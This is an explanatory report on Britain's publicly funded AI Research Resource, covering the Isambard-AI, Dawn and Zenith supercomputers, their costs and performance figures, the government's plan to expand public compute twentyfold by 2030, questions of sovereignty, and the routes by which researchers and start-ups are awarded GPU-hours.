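# Britain's AI Research Resource: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the allocation of public computing power

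## The first machines: Isambard-AI and Dawn

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the United Kingdom's publicly funded pool of supercomputers for artificial intelligence. It opened in July 2025 with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, and ministers have promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives its purpose as relieving an "acute under-provision" of public computing power for AI research. The pool is small compared with what the large technology companies own, so somebody has to decide whose work runs on it. The candidates are university researchers, start-ups, projects that serve national priorities, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangers.

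"Compute" usually means the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with thousands of circuits that calculate in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI training, which mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers and can be split among many circuits. Operators allocate time on these chips in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour, so a project that runs 100 chips for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU-hours.

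### Fewer than a thousand chips

In 2022 the government asked a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, to work out what computing the country would need over the next decade. The panel's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published in March 2023, counted 984 Nvidia A100s, a leading AI chip at the time, available to researchers nationwide across three systems. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer alone had about 14,000, though AI researchers shared it with other sciences. Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. Britain's fastest public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, was little help for AI because it ran on ordinary processors.

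Universities could rent chips from commercial cloud providers, but researchers told the panel that this was prohibitively expensive at scale, and rented chips often lacked the fast connections that let hundreds of them work on one problem. The panel cited a project in which Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind used neural networks to solve the equations of quantum chemistry. The team used 850,000 GPU-hours on a German supercomputer. On British public machines, the same work would have occupied every one of those 984 A100s for 36 days. Some academics borrowed time from private companies, but the panel thought this too haphazard a basis for public research. Small firms also had difficulty getting access. A scheme that helped AI start-ups find compute could have supported ten times as many teams.

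The panel's sixth recommendation was a dedicated AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade chips, running by summer 2023. French researchers had trained BLOOM, a large open language model, on 384 A100s over four months, so 3,000 chips would be enough for several such runs at once, along with many smaller experiments. The panel thought any AI researcher in the country should get enough computing time for exploratory work, and that larger projects, including commercial ones, should compete for time in frequent open calls.

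### From £100 million to £300 million

That spring, the government accepted the idea and committed £100 million to it, part of a £900 million package for public computing. On 1 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, ministers tripled the sum to £300 million. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the government set aside £225 million for Isambard-AI and promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, priority access. The remaining £75 million went to Dell for Dawn, according to ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding*.

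Later accounts give a smaller total. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the first stage at £250 million and does not explain the difference. Dawn may account for it, though this is only an inference. ITPro reported in 2023 that a second phase of Dawn would follow in 2024 and increase its performance tenfold. But according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the technology minister Narayan (2026), Dawn had about 1,024 chips in both July 2025 and April 2026, so this expansion had not happened. If ministers had intended most of the £75 million for the second phase and then not spent it, the total would be close to £250 million.

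*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper by the Bristol team, puts the cost of their machine at over £200 million for hardware, and over £300 million including electricity and staff for five to six years. This lifetime cost for one site is easy to confuse with the £300 million announced in 2023 for both machines.

### What the money bought

The size of Isambard-AI was determined by the electricity available. In July 2023 officials asked supercomputer centres whether any could house a large AI machine within twelve months. The University of Bristol was already preparing a site for a smaller computer, in a car park at the National Composites Centre on the edge of the city. The site had up to 5 megawatts of spare power. The university proposed 3,000 GPUs, the Review's minimum. The government then asked for as many GPUs as 5 megawatts could power, and the manufacturer, Hewlett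 Packard Enterprise (HPE), fitted in 5,448.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines a general-purpose processor and an H100-class GPU in one package, which shortens the distance data travels between them and wastes less energy. Each node holds four of these chips, and a fast network links the 1,362 nodes. The system is liquid-cooled. Many AI researchers have only worked on commercial clouds, so McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed the system to be used through a web page and interactive notebooks, as well as the command line and job queue of a traditional supercomputer.

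Dawn is smaller than Isambard-AI and was built faster. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*, it has 1,024 Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips in 256 Dell servers. StackHPC, a small British company, worked on it with Intel and Dell, and Intel says that installation took less than four weeks. Choosing Intel gave Britain a second kind of AI chip when Nvidia dominated the market. The Review had recommended such variety, at least in regional centres. However, researchers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia hardware before running it on Dawn.

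If every chip ran nonstop for a year, Isambard-AI would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours and Dawn about 9 million. Maintenance and gaps between jobs make the actual supply lower.

### Two speeds for one machine

Descriptions of Isambard-AI give its speed as either a little over 200 petaFLOPS or 21 exaFLOPS, which is about a hundred times more. FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, that is, additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaFLOPS is a million billion of these per second, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand times more. The two speeds are for the same chips working with numbers of different lengths.

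Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of weather or fusion reactors often need that precision because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise arithmetic. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but that is enough for much of the training of a language model, and a chip can move and multiply many more short numbers than long ones per second.

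The double-precision figure comes from an actual run of Linpack, a test in which the machine solves an enormous set of simultaneous equations. TOP500 uses it to rank supercomputers twice a year. Isambard-AI reached 216.5 petaFLOPS out of a theoretical 278.6. The run lasted 58 minutes and used 92.5% of the nodes, according to Lockwood's technical notes in *Isambard AI*. A good score is evidence that the chips and the network between them keep working under full load. But it is a poor guide to performance on AI work, which seldom needs 64-bit numbers and depends much more on how quickly the machine can read data from storage.

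The 21 exaFLOPS figure is calculated rather than measured. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give each chip a peak of roughly 4 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, and 5,448 chips at that rate make just under 22 exaFLOPS. Real training runs fall well short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another, and some steps need more than 8 bits per number. The 4 petaFLOPS figure also depends on the chip skipping zeros arranged in a set pattern, without which the peak is about half as high.

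The thirtyfold increase in AI computing that ministers advertised at Bletchley should be read with the same care. The two machines together have 6,472 chips, less than seven times the 984 that the panel had counted. The rest of the claimed gain, a factor of about four and a half, must come from the greater speed of each new chip. The Bristol team made its thirtyfold comparison in 8-bit arithmetic, in which the new chips are fastest.

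Dawn did less well than Isambard-AI on Linpack. TOP500's *Dawn* records 19.46 petaFLOPS, or 36% of the machine's theoretical peak of 53.85, while Isambard-AI reached 78% of its peak. Dawn's score dates from November 2023, when the machine was weeks old, and later tuning may have improved it. At the recorded score, each chip in Dawn performs about 19 trillion operations per second, compared with 43 trillion for each chip in Isambard-AI. GPU-hours are a convenient unit for sharing out time, but a GPU-hour on Dawn is not the same amount of computing as one on Isambard-AI.

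### Late by the promise, quick by the usual standard

The panel's target of summer 2023 passed before Bristol had a contract. The government gave new dates at Bletchley. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder, said in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* that Dawn would be fully operational by the end of 2023 and Isambard-AI in summer 2024. In July 2024, according to Narayan, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn offered limited early access on around 400 of its chips. The AIRR opened in July 2025, a year after the date given for Isambard-AI and about eighteen months after the date given for Dawn.

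The summer 2024 date looks doubtful even given what people knew when ministers announced it. Bristol had awarded the contract to HPE in mid-October 2023 and planned to have the machine working within twelve months, which pointed to autumn 2024. By summer the team could offer a pilot of 168 chips. These went into a prefabricated data centre that arrived by lorry on 11 March 2024, and fifteen days later the team powered them up and repeated the factory tests. In April, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected early users on the pilot in May or June and the full system by the end of the year.

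This was still fast for a public supercomputer. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives three to five years as the normal time from funding to operation and less than two for Isambard-AI. The university is praising its own project, but the dates support its claim, with about 21 months between contract and launch. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated the AIRR for the government, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with other government infrastructure. The pace was more ordinary by the computer industry's expectations, because suppliers had told the Future of Compute panel that they could deliver a machine nearly five times as powerful in double precision about 18 months after a contract.

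The lost year mattered more than it would have for a road or a laboratory building because chips become outdated faster. Bristol had picked the most capable chip it could buy in autumn 2023, but most researchers first got to use it nearly two years later.

### Falling down the list

Isambard-AI entered the TOP500 in June 2025 as the 11th most powerful computer in the world and held that place in November. Dawn entered at 41st in November 2023 and was 92nd two years later. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI was 15th and Dawn 117th in the November 2026 list.

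Newer machines overtook both Isambard-AI and Dawn, though neither had become slower. One was LineShine, a Chinese system that entered the list in first place in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Another was Lux, built for the US Department of Energy, which ranked 14th (Roach, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026). But age does not explain every lost place. The South Korean machine that came in at 12th, with 342.6 petaFLOPS, uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026), so it must have ranked higher because it has more of them.

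Isambard-AI's fall of four places in a year is a poor measure of how quickly it is ageing, because the list covers only machines whose owners submit a score, and the companies that buy most AI chips have little reason to. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest in the list's 33 years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the drop to AI data centres, which are taking the new hardware. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100 chips, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. On that estimate, Isambard-AI has about one part in 2,750 of the total, and its share is shrinking much faster than its rank is falling.

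A researcher who wins 10,000 GPU-hours in Bristol can do as much computation with them as in 2025, but the hours are less useful in fields where the researcher competes with company laboratories, which keep adding computing power. Cambridge already runs a 2026 machine with AMD chips that TOP500 lists at 34.77 petaFLOPS, nearly twice Dawn's score. The UK government's Review put the typical life of computing hardware at five to seven years, and the Bristol team planned for five or six. On that plan, Isambard-AI will still be running in 2030, with chips the university chose in 2023.

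## The plan to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030

In August 2024, while Isambard-AI was still under construction, Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. About £800 million of this was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and the other £500 million was for enlarging the AIRR. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. Salmon describes "protracted arguments" between the two sides over whether Edinburgh's funding had ever existed. The decision left the AIRR without a plan to grow beyond its first two machines.

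### Clifford's target

Within days of winning the July election, the government had commissioned a new strategy from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. His AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared on 13 January 2025 and sorts computing power by who controls it. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, so that the government can direct it to national priorities quickly. Domestic compute is also in Britain, but private companies own and run it. International compute is in other countries, and British researchers get access to it through agreements with friendly governments.

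On this definition, compute is sovereign if British public bodies decide who uses it, regardless of who made the chips. Even capacity that the government rents from a cloud company can count if officials allocate the computing time.

Clifford recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months. His main reason was that AI work needs more computing power every year, so a public machine that stays the same size falls behind. He also argued that twenty times the capacity would not cost twenty times as much, because each generation of chips does more for the same price.

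The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funded the AIRR, accepted the target on the same day. In its response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers called the expansion "critical if the UK is to keep pace". They promised to begin with a new facility that would at least double the AIRR, and to "lock in a site and suppliers in 2025". They also extended the life of ARCHER2, Edinburgh's existing supercomputer, to November 2026.

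### What the money has to buy

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, set the target at 420 AI exaFLOPS, up from 21, measured at the low precision that AI work uses. Over £1 billion would go to the AIRR, and up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers had shelved the Edinburgh project in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025 with slightly less money.

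The starting figure of 21 is the theoretical peak of Isambard-AI alone, so it seems to exclude Dawn. The Roadmap also does not specify the numerical precision at which officials will measure future machines. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, typically at about twice their 8-bit rate. If officials measured new machines at 4 bits and old ones at 8, they could declare the target met with roughly half as much new hardware.

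DSIT planned to keep purpose-built supercomputers at the centre, mainly for training large models. It would rent cloud capacity to meet peaks in demand and handle much of the inference (running a model after it has been trained). Private partners might design, build and even operate new machines, as long as the government kept control over access.

Most of the spending comes late. The Roadmap includes about £250 million for AI computing in the phase that began in 2025 and about £750 million in the phase that begins in 2027, with annual investment passing £300 million in 2029. Waiting has an advantage, since a pound buys more computation in 2029 than in 2025, but researchers have to make do with the early machines for most of the period.

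Expanding public compute twentyfold in five years means multiplying it by about 1.8 each year. Isambard-AI's hardware cost a little over £200 million, or roughly £10 million per exaFLOPS. The plan is to add 399 exaFLOPS for about £1 billion, or £2.5 million per exaFLOPS. That budget is five times the cost of Isambard-AI's hardware, and each pound has to buy four times as much speed. Of the 1.8-fold annual growth, better chips would account for a factor of about 1.3 and the larger budget for a factor of about 1.4. The chips have to improve faster than that, because the £1 billion must also cover items such as buildings and power connections.

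In the Roadmap, DSIT also expects demand for compute "at the frontier of AI", where companies train the most capable models, to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, but it gives no starting year. If the forecast starts from 2025, demand would grow more than sixfold a year, and the AIRR in 2030 would be 500 times smaller relative to that demand than it was at launch. Even with a 2023 start, demand would grow almost fourfold a year, about double the planned rate for the AIRR.

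This comparison is a little unfair, because few university groups are trying to build the world's largest model. Training BLOOM took only 384 chips, and a larger AIRR could support many projects of that size. But the AIRR will not "keep pace" with the frontier in the ordinary sense. According to DSIT, the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025. The AIRR's £1 billion over five years is less than 0.5% of that.

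### One new machine in Cambridge

Isambard-AI and Dawn had the same number of chips in April 2026 as when the AIRR opened, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament. The government had announced the first expansion in January 2026, with £36 million to increase the computing power at Cambridge sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Neowin's *DAWN supercomputer to get sixfold processing increase with AMD MI355X chips* gave spring as the date for full operation.

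The new machine, Zenith, missed that date. It entered early access in August 2026, by invitation only and "not yet available for projects", according to Cambridge Research Computing Services' *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The university has also held a formal launch with AMD's chief executive, according to the same service's *Zenith*. The machine runs, but a launch event is weak evidence that an ordinary AIRR project can get time on it.

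Each of Zenith's AMD chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough in principle to hold a model with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 8 bits each. Users of Isambard-AI will have to adapt some of their software to run on Zenith, as they do for Dawn, because each of the AIRR's three machines now has chips from a different manufacturer.

On a generous estimate, the sixfold increase would bring the AIRR to about 45 AI exaFLOPS, against the target of 420. This estimate treats Dawn's 1,024 chips as equal to those in Isambard-AI, which gives Dawn about 4 AI exaFLOPS, and six times that is 24. The true total is likely to be lower, because Dawn's chips are slower. "Sixfold" probably refers to low-precision arithmetic, since the Cambridge AMD machine in the TOP500 list, presumably Zenith, has less than twice Dawn's score in double precision. Some of the new capacity may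 also go to other scientists, because the £36 million supports a separate scheme, the National Computational Resource, as well as the AIRR, according to insideHPC.

Even on the generous estimate, then, the AIRR has reached little more than a tenth of its target.

### The £750 million machine without a home

Most of the remainder is supposed to come from a single system. In June 2026 the Prime Minister announced £750 million for a "heterogeneous" AIRR supercomputer, meaning one that combines several kinds of chip. This is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh, but it is probably not new money, since the sum matches the Roadmap's provisional allocation for AIRR expansion from 2027.

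DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice last updated on 29 July, invited organisations with experience of running national computing services to offer a site. The first phase should start in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts of power, and full service should follow in the financial year 2029/30 with 20 to 30 megawatts in total. Respondents had until 10 August, and DSIT said it was not yet committing to fund anyone. Eighteen months earlier, ministers had expected to choose a site and suppliers for the AIRR's next facility by the end of 2025.

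Power limited Isambard-AI, so it is a useful check on the plan for the new machine. Isambard-AI gets its 21 exaFLOPS from about 5 megawatts, or roughly 4 exaFLOPS per megawatt. If Bristol and Cambridge together supply 45 exaFLOPS, the AIRR needs another 375. To provide all of that from 30 megawatts, the new system would need 12.5 exaFLOPS per megawatt, three times what Isambard-AI manages. With 20 megawatts, it would have to be more than four times as efficient as Isambard-AI. Hardware from the end of the decade may well be that efficient. Cloud capacity could also fill part of the gap. Under the Roadmap, purchasing was due to start in 2025, but in July 2026 DSIT still described the AIRR's cloud service as a future addition.

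The timetable is the weaker point because full service in 2029/30 only just meets the 2030 target. Isambard-AI opened a year later than ministers had said it would, and a similar delay would leave the AIRR well short of a twentyfold expansion at the deadline.

### Edinburgh, a year late

Edinburgh's machine has a site but no supplier yet. It will belong to a different service from the AIRR, one that mainly runs simulations for the physical sciences, but it will be a large GPU system that can also do AI work. Under the Roadmap, it was due to come online in early 2027. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reports in its autumn newsletter that procurement began only at the end of July 2026 (EPCC, 2026). It expects to announce the winning bidder in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028.

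The building work is on schedule. Contractors are expanding a computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts. The supercomputer can use 24 of those, almost five times what Isambard-AI has. UKRI chose to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives, a decision that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls inexplicable. In the meantime, only ARCHER2 users whose programs already run on GPUs could use the AIRR.

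Parsons sees one benefit in the delay. Other European countries installed large GPU systems first, and scientists there and in Britain have used the time to rewrite common simulation programs to run on GPUs. Several important programs should work on the Edinburgh system from its first day.

### Buying chips before they are ready

Of the £750 million for the AIRR's machine, £400 million is reserved for specialised chips. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, divides this sum into two purchases. The first is an "advanced market commitment" of up to £150 million, under which the government agrees to buy hardware before it is ready for sale. A young company can show such a contract to investors as proof that it has a customer. The second purchase, of £250 million, comes later.

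DSIT had planned to award the money in the summer, but the award came in December from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had taken over responsibility for the AIRR. The department's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) names three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose hardware will go into the AIRR, and puts the contracts at £146.8 million. The announcement did not divide the total between the companies or set delivery dates, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The next milestone is the first phase of the new machine in early 2028.

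It is therefore too early to say how many exaFLOPS the contracts will add. At the average price the expansion plan requires, £146.8 million should buy about 59, nearly three times the capacity of Isambard-AI. But exaFLOPS may be the wrong unit for these products, which are for inference. When a language model writes an answer, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new word or part of a word, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. A chip that shortens this wait could answer many more questions per second without a high peak speed. The purchase might therefore help researchers greatly even if it adds little towards the expansion target.

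It might also go badly, because all three companies are trying to bring new technology to market. The government says the approaches under consideration include using light to help power chips. If a design is late or hard to program, AIRR users get less computing time than the same money would have bought from Nvidia or AMD. The government is also both a shareholder and an early customer, since its Sovereign AI fund has invested in Fractile and OLIX. That is a reasonable way to build an industry, but it makes the £146.8 million partly industrial policy, so it is misleading to count all of it as provision for researchers.

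That leaves £350 million of the budget for established hardware, and this sum must also cover the data centre.

### How sovereign is an American machine?

Until those British chips arrive, every accelerator in the AIRR comes from Nvidia, Intel or AMD, which are all American companies. All three machines still count as sovereign compute under Clifford's definition, because British public bodies decide who uses them.

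The Roadmap similarly describes sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters most, by directing compute to national priorities and protecting sensitive data. "We do not define sovereignty as isolation or self-sufficiency," DSIT wrote. The Roadmap also says the AIRR's expansion should produce capacity that is physically in the UK, and not just rented from abroad. Yet DSIT later imagines a data centre in which the chips, systems and software are all British designs, and says this would show "what sovereign capability truly looks like". By that standard, the AIRR has hardly begun to provide sovereign capability. DSIT uses the same word for control over computing time and control over the technology, which cost very different amounts.

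The first kind of control is real but temporary. A hostile foreign government could not easily stop chips already running in Bristol. But it could refuse to license the export of their successors, as the United States does with advanced AI chips for China, and press the manufacturers to withdraw spare parts and software updates. British officials can count on allocating Isambard-AI's time for roughly its planned life, after which they will need another country's permission to replace it.

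In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. British firms that had started building on the models lost access overnight. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", since a country that rents its AI from abroad cannot control whether it keeps access.

The episode is good evidence of the danger but a weaker argument for supercomputers. Washington cut off access to models, and Isambard-AI, though working normally, could not have replaced them because Anthropic does not release its models' parameters. British users could have run openly available models on the public machines, which would have helped those who did not need the most capable systems. Good relations with the company offered no protection either. A year earlier, the Roadmap had listed a partnership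 with Anthropic among the early achievements of the government's Sovereign AI Unit, describing it as a way to gain a British "stake" in frontier AI.

Building an equivalent model in Britain would take far more computing power. Anthropic can use about 220,000 chips at one site, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Even if each were no faster than an Isambard-AI chip, they would provide about 850 AI exaFLOPS, twice what the whole AIRR is supposed to have in 2030. The AIRR also has to divide its capacity among many users, while a company can use most of a site for a single model.

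The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, concludes that Britain should concentrate on securing access to AI and not try to own every part of it. The numbers support this view. DSIT accepts much of it in the Hardware Plan, where ministers say they "will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains" and hope for "strategic leverage" in a few areas such as chip design. But access is secure only if the supplier has something to lose by withdrawing it, and in June 2026 Britain evidently did not have enough leverage to get an exemption in advance. Orders worth £146.8 million will not provide that leverage soon. The AIRR does give ministers a reserve of computing time that they can assign without US approval, at least until the chips wear out, though its value depends on who receives it.

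## Who gets computer time: the access routes and the reserved shares

The government promised the first share of computing time to one of its own teams, the Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). UKRI said in November 2023 that the team would use its "priority access" for research into developing frontier AI safely, but did not explain what priority meant. It could mean a place at the front of the queue, which would delay other users little as long as the Taskforce seldom needed the machine, or a reserved block of chips that nobody else could use even when they were idle.

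In his Action Plan of January 2025, Clifford proposed letting programme directors decide who gets computer time. Each would have a mission and wide freedom to award time to projects that served it. Managers at DARPA, the American defence research agency, choose what to fund in much the same way. A director can move quickly and back an unusual idea that a committee would mark down. But a lot then depends on one person's judgement, and rejected applicants have no scores to challenge.

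DSIT adopted the aim, but the allocation model in its Compute Roadmap, published that July, has no directors. Two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, instead received something close to the autonomy that Clifford had in mind.

### "Inclusivity, but not equality"

DSIT complained that operators of earlier public machines had favoured "high throughput rather than high impact". The easiest way to keep a supercomputer busy is to run many small jobs. A large training run is harder to schedule because it needs hundreds of chips free at once, and some sit idle while the rest finish other work.

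Under the new model's five principles, DSIT would back national priorities, prefer "big bets over small wins", make decisions quickly, and use the machines in emergencies such as a public health threat. The remaining principle, "Inclusivity, but not equality", means that anyone may apply but DSIT will not spread the capacity thinly. It favours projects with AI at their core, credible plans and clear outcomes. The Future of Compute panel, by contrast, wanted every AI researcher in the country to have enough computer time for exploratory work.

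The general-use track keeps part of the panel's idea. It gives short awards to academics, companies and public bodies through a light application process. A separate track for mission-driven science awards computer time through structured calls in fields the government has chosen, such as nuclear fusion and medical research. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit have dedicated tracks, and each decides who uses its capacity.

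DSIT argues that AISI needs its own track because it has to work independently, at scale and in secure computing environments. AISI needs compute to evaluate models and to red-team them, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. An open call would suit this work badly, because AISI could hardly send outside reviewers its plans for testing an unreleased model or wait months for a deadline. The case for the Sovereign AI Unit's track is more commercial. The unit has up to £500 million to back British AI companies, and it can also offer promising firms computing time.

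DSIT did not say how many GPU-hours either body would get, or how much would be left for everyone else.

### What a million GPU-hours amounts to

An award of 1 million GPU-hours, the ceiling on two of the routes, is about 2% of the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year. A team that uses it up in six months has the equivalent of 228 chips running day and night. Training BLOOM took about 1.1 million GPU-hours on older, slower chips, so an award this large is enough to train a substantial language model, but not nearly enough to train the most capable ones.

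Users don't pay for computer time, but it costs money to provide. If Isambard-AI lasts five years and users keep it 90% busy, the £225 million set aside for it will provide about 215 million GPU-hours, at roughly £1 each before running costs. The Bristol team's lifetime figure of over £300 million raises this to about £1.40. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* puts the government's investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn together at over £350 million by 2030, which works out at almost the same £1.40 per GPU-hour if the same assumptions apply to both machines.

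The full cost rises to about £1.80 per GPU-hour if the machine is used only 70% of the time. On the more favourable assumption of higher use, an award of a million GPU-hours is a public subsidy of about £1.4 million.

### Starting small

Most newcomers start with the Gateway route. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes it as suitable for first-time users and people who want to test their code before asking for more computer time. Researchers from British universities, companies and other organisations can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months. That is enough to run a little more than one of Isambard-AI's four-chip nodes for the whole period.

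Small and medium-sized businesses can apply for Rapid Access instead. UKRI gives them 20,000 GPU-hours over three months to develop AI products that are not yet on the market. UKRI accepts applications for both routes at any time and assesses them promptly, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

The next step up was Innovator, which opened in November 2025 and closed on 16 January 2026. It provided between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. UKRI expected applicants to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. For those who had not, the first month was a trial, and UKRI held back the full award until they showed the project was feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours.

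This is a sensible precaution, since a group that wins a large award can spend months getting its software to run. But using up 10,000 GPU-hours shows that a program runs on many chips, and is only weak evidence that the research is good. It is close to the utilisation measure that DSIT had criticised in the Roadmap.

### The large calls, and a lottery

The first mission-driven call, AI for Science, closed on 21 December 2025, according to C2D3's *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*. Applicants could ask for between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or Dawn, to use over six months. Their projects had to be in materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies or AI for scientific discovery. The total budget was 8 million GPU-hours, enough for eight of the largest awards or forty of the smallest.

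Two independent experts reviewed each application, and UKRI then sorted them into three tiers. The top tier had first claim on the time, and the middle tier could receive what remained. Where a tier held more good applications than the budget could cover, UKRI could draw lots. The usual argument for such a lottery is that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but cannot reliably rank the strong ones, so drawing lots avoids a ranking they cannot justify. A lottery is harder to reconcile with "big bets over small wins", which assumes that somebody can recognise the big bets in advance.

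A second large call, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), followed in June 2026. It covered the same fields and offered the same 8 million GPU-hours, all on Isambard-AI, which is about 17% of the machine's theoretical annual supply. Awards ranged from 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours, over six or twelve months. The lower minimum meant the call could also serve the medium-sized projects that had previously gone to Innovator.

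This time the applicants reviewed one another. Each received up to five proposals to score, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. This appeals to UKRI because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Applicants might mark down their competitors, so UKRI divided them into pools with separate budgets and had each person score proposals from a different pool. That way, a harsh score could not improve the reviewer's own chances. A company may still be reluctant to show its research plans to strangers in the same field.

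Companies, unlike universities, also had to contribute their own money, because British subsidy law limits how much of a project the state can support. For a small firm doing experimental development, the donated compute could make up at most 45% of the project's eligible costs. If officials valued a GPU-hour at £1, a small firm that received 100,000 GPU-hours would need a project costing at least £222,000 and would have to find £122,000 of that itself.

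In both calls the reviewers only advised, and a joint team from UKRI and the responsible department (by 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, or BIST) made the final decision. The government also reserved the right to pause any project so that urgent national work could use the chips, which applies the Roadmap's principle about emergencies. Ministers intend to keep this control as the AIRR grows. For the £750 million machine, DSIT told potential hosts that it would set the access policy and the host would run the site.

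### Computing time as an investment tool

The Sovereign AI Unit first offered computer time to academics. On 30 June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited research groups in universities and public laboratories to propose short projects on Isambard-AI, which was still in testing. The priorities were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. Applicants answered 17 questions online, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the applications. The call closed after one week, which favoured groups that already had a project ready. The selection criteria also included experience of frontier AI research on GPUs.

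By 2026 the unit had turned to start-ups. In April the UK government named six that would receive time on the AIRR: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The unit also obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them, which gives the public a chance to buy a stake in return for its computing time. That chance is valuable only if the company does well and the unit has money to invest.

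Each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality, and a real need for large amounts of compute. Cosine is using its time to train a large coding model for regulated industries such as finance. Its chief executive, Alistair Pullen, says in NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* that the company had the people and data but never this much compute.

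The Sovereign AI unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 1.4 times what the whole of Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The total probably overstates the need, because firms ask for more of something when it is free, but the average request was about a third of a million GPU-hours, well within the limit.

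The unit responded in June by doubling the compute available to start-ups, but did not give the old or new amount. Twenty awards of 1 million GPU-hours each, all used within a year, would take about 42% of Isambard-AI's theoretical supply, or about 47% of what it delivers at 90% use. Salmon reports that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics evaluated, but the evaluators warned that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity" as further allocations began, particularly those through Sovereign AI.

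Two other offers followed in the summer of 2026. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reported in June that Narayan had announced funding to give developers of open-source AI access to computing power. In July, officials offered credits with commercial cloud providers instead of time on the government's own machines. Under the *Cloud access call* (UK government, 2026), small and medium-sized firms had a week to apply for up to £400,000 each. BIST planned to choose about 20 projects, at a total cost of up to £8 million. If too many firms applied, officials would screen the applications for national benefit and practicality, then hold a ballot.

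### What is open now

The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists only Gateway and Rapid Access as still open. The official list has no separate route for open-source developers, who can apply through Gateway like anyone else.

| Route | Who may apply | Size and length of award | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, 3 months | UKRI | Open |
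| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU-hours, 3 months | UKRI | Open |
| Innovator | Researchers and firms, normally after a smaller award | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, 6 months | UKRI | Closed January 2026 |
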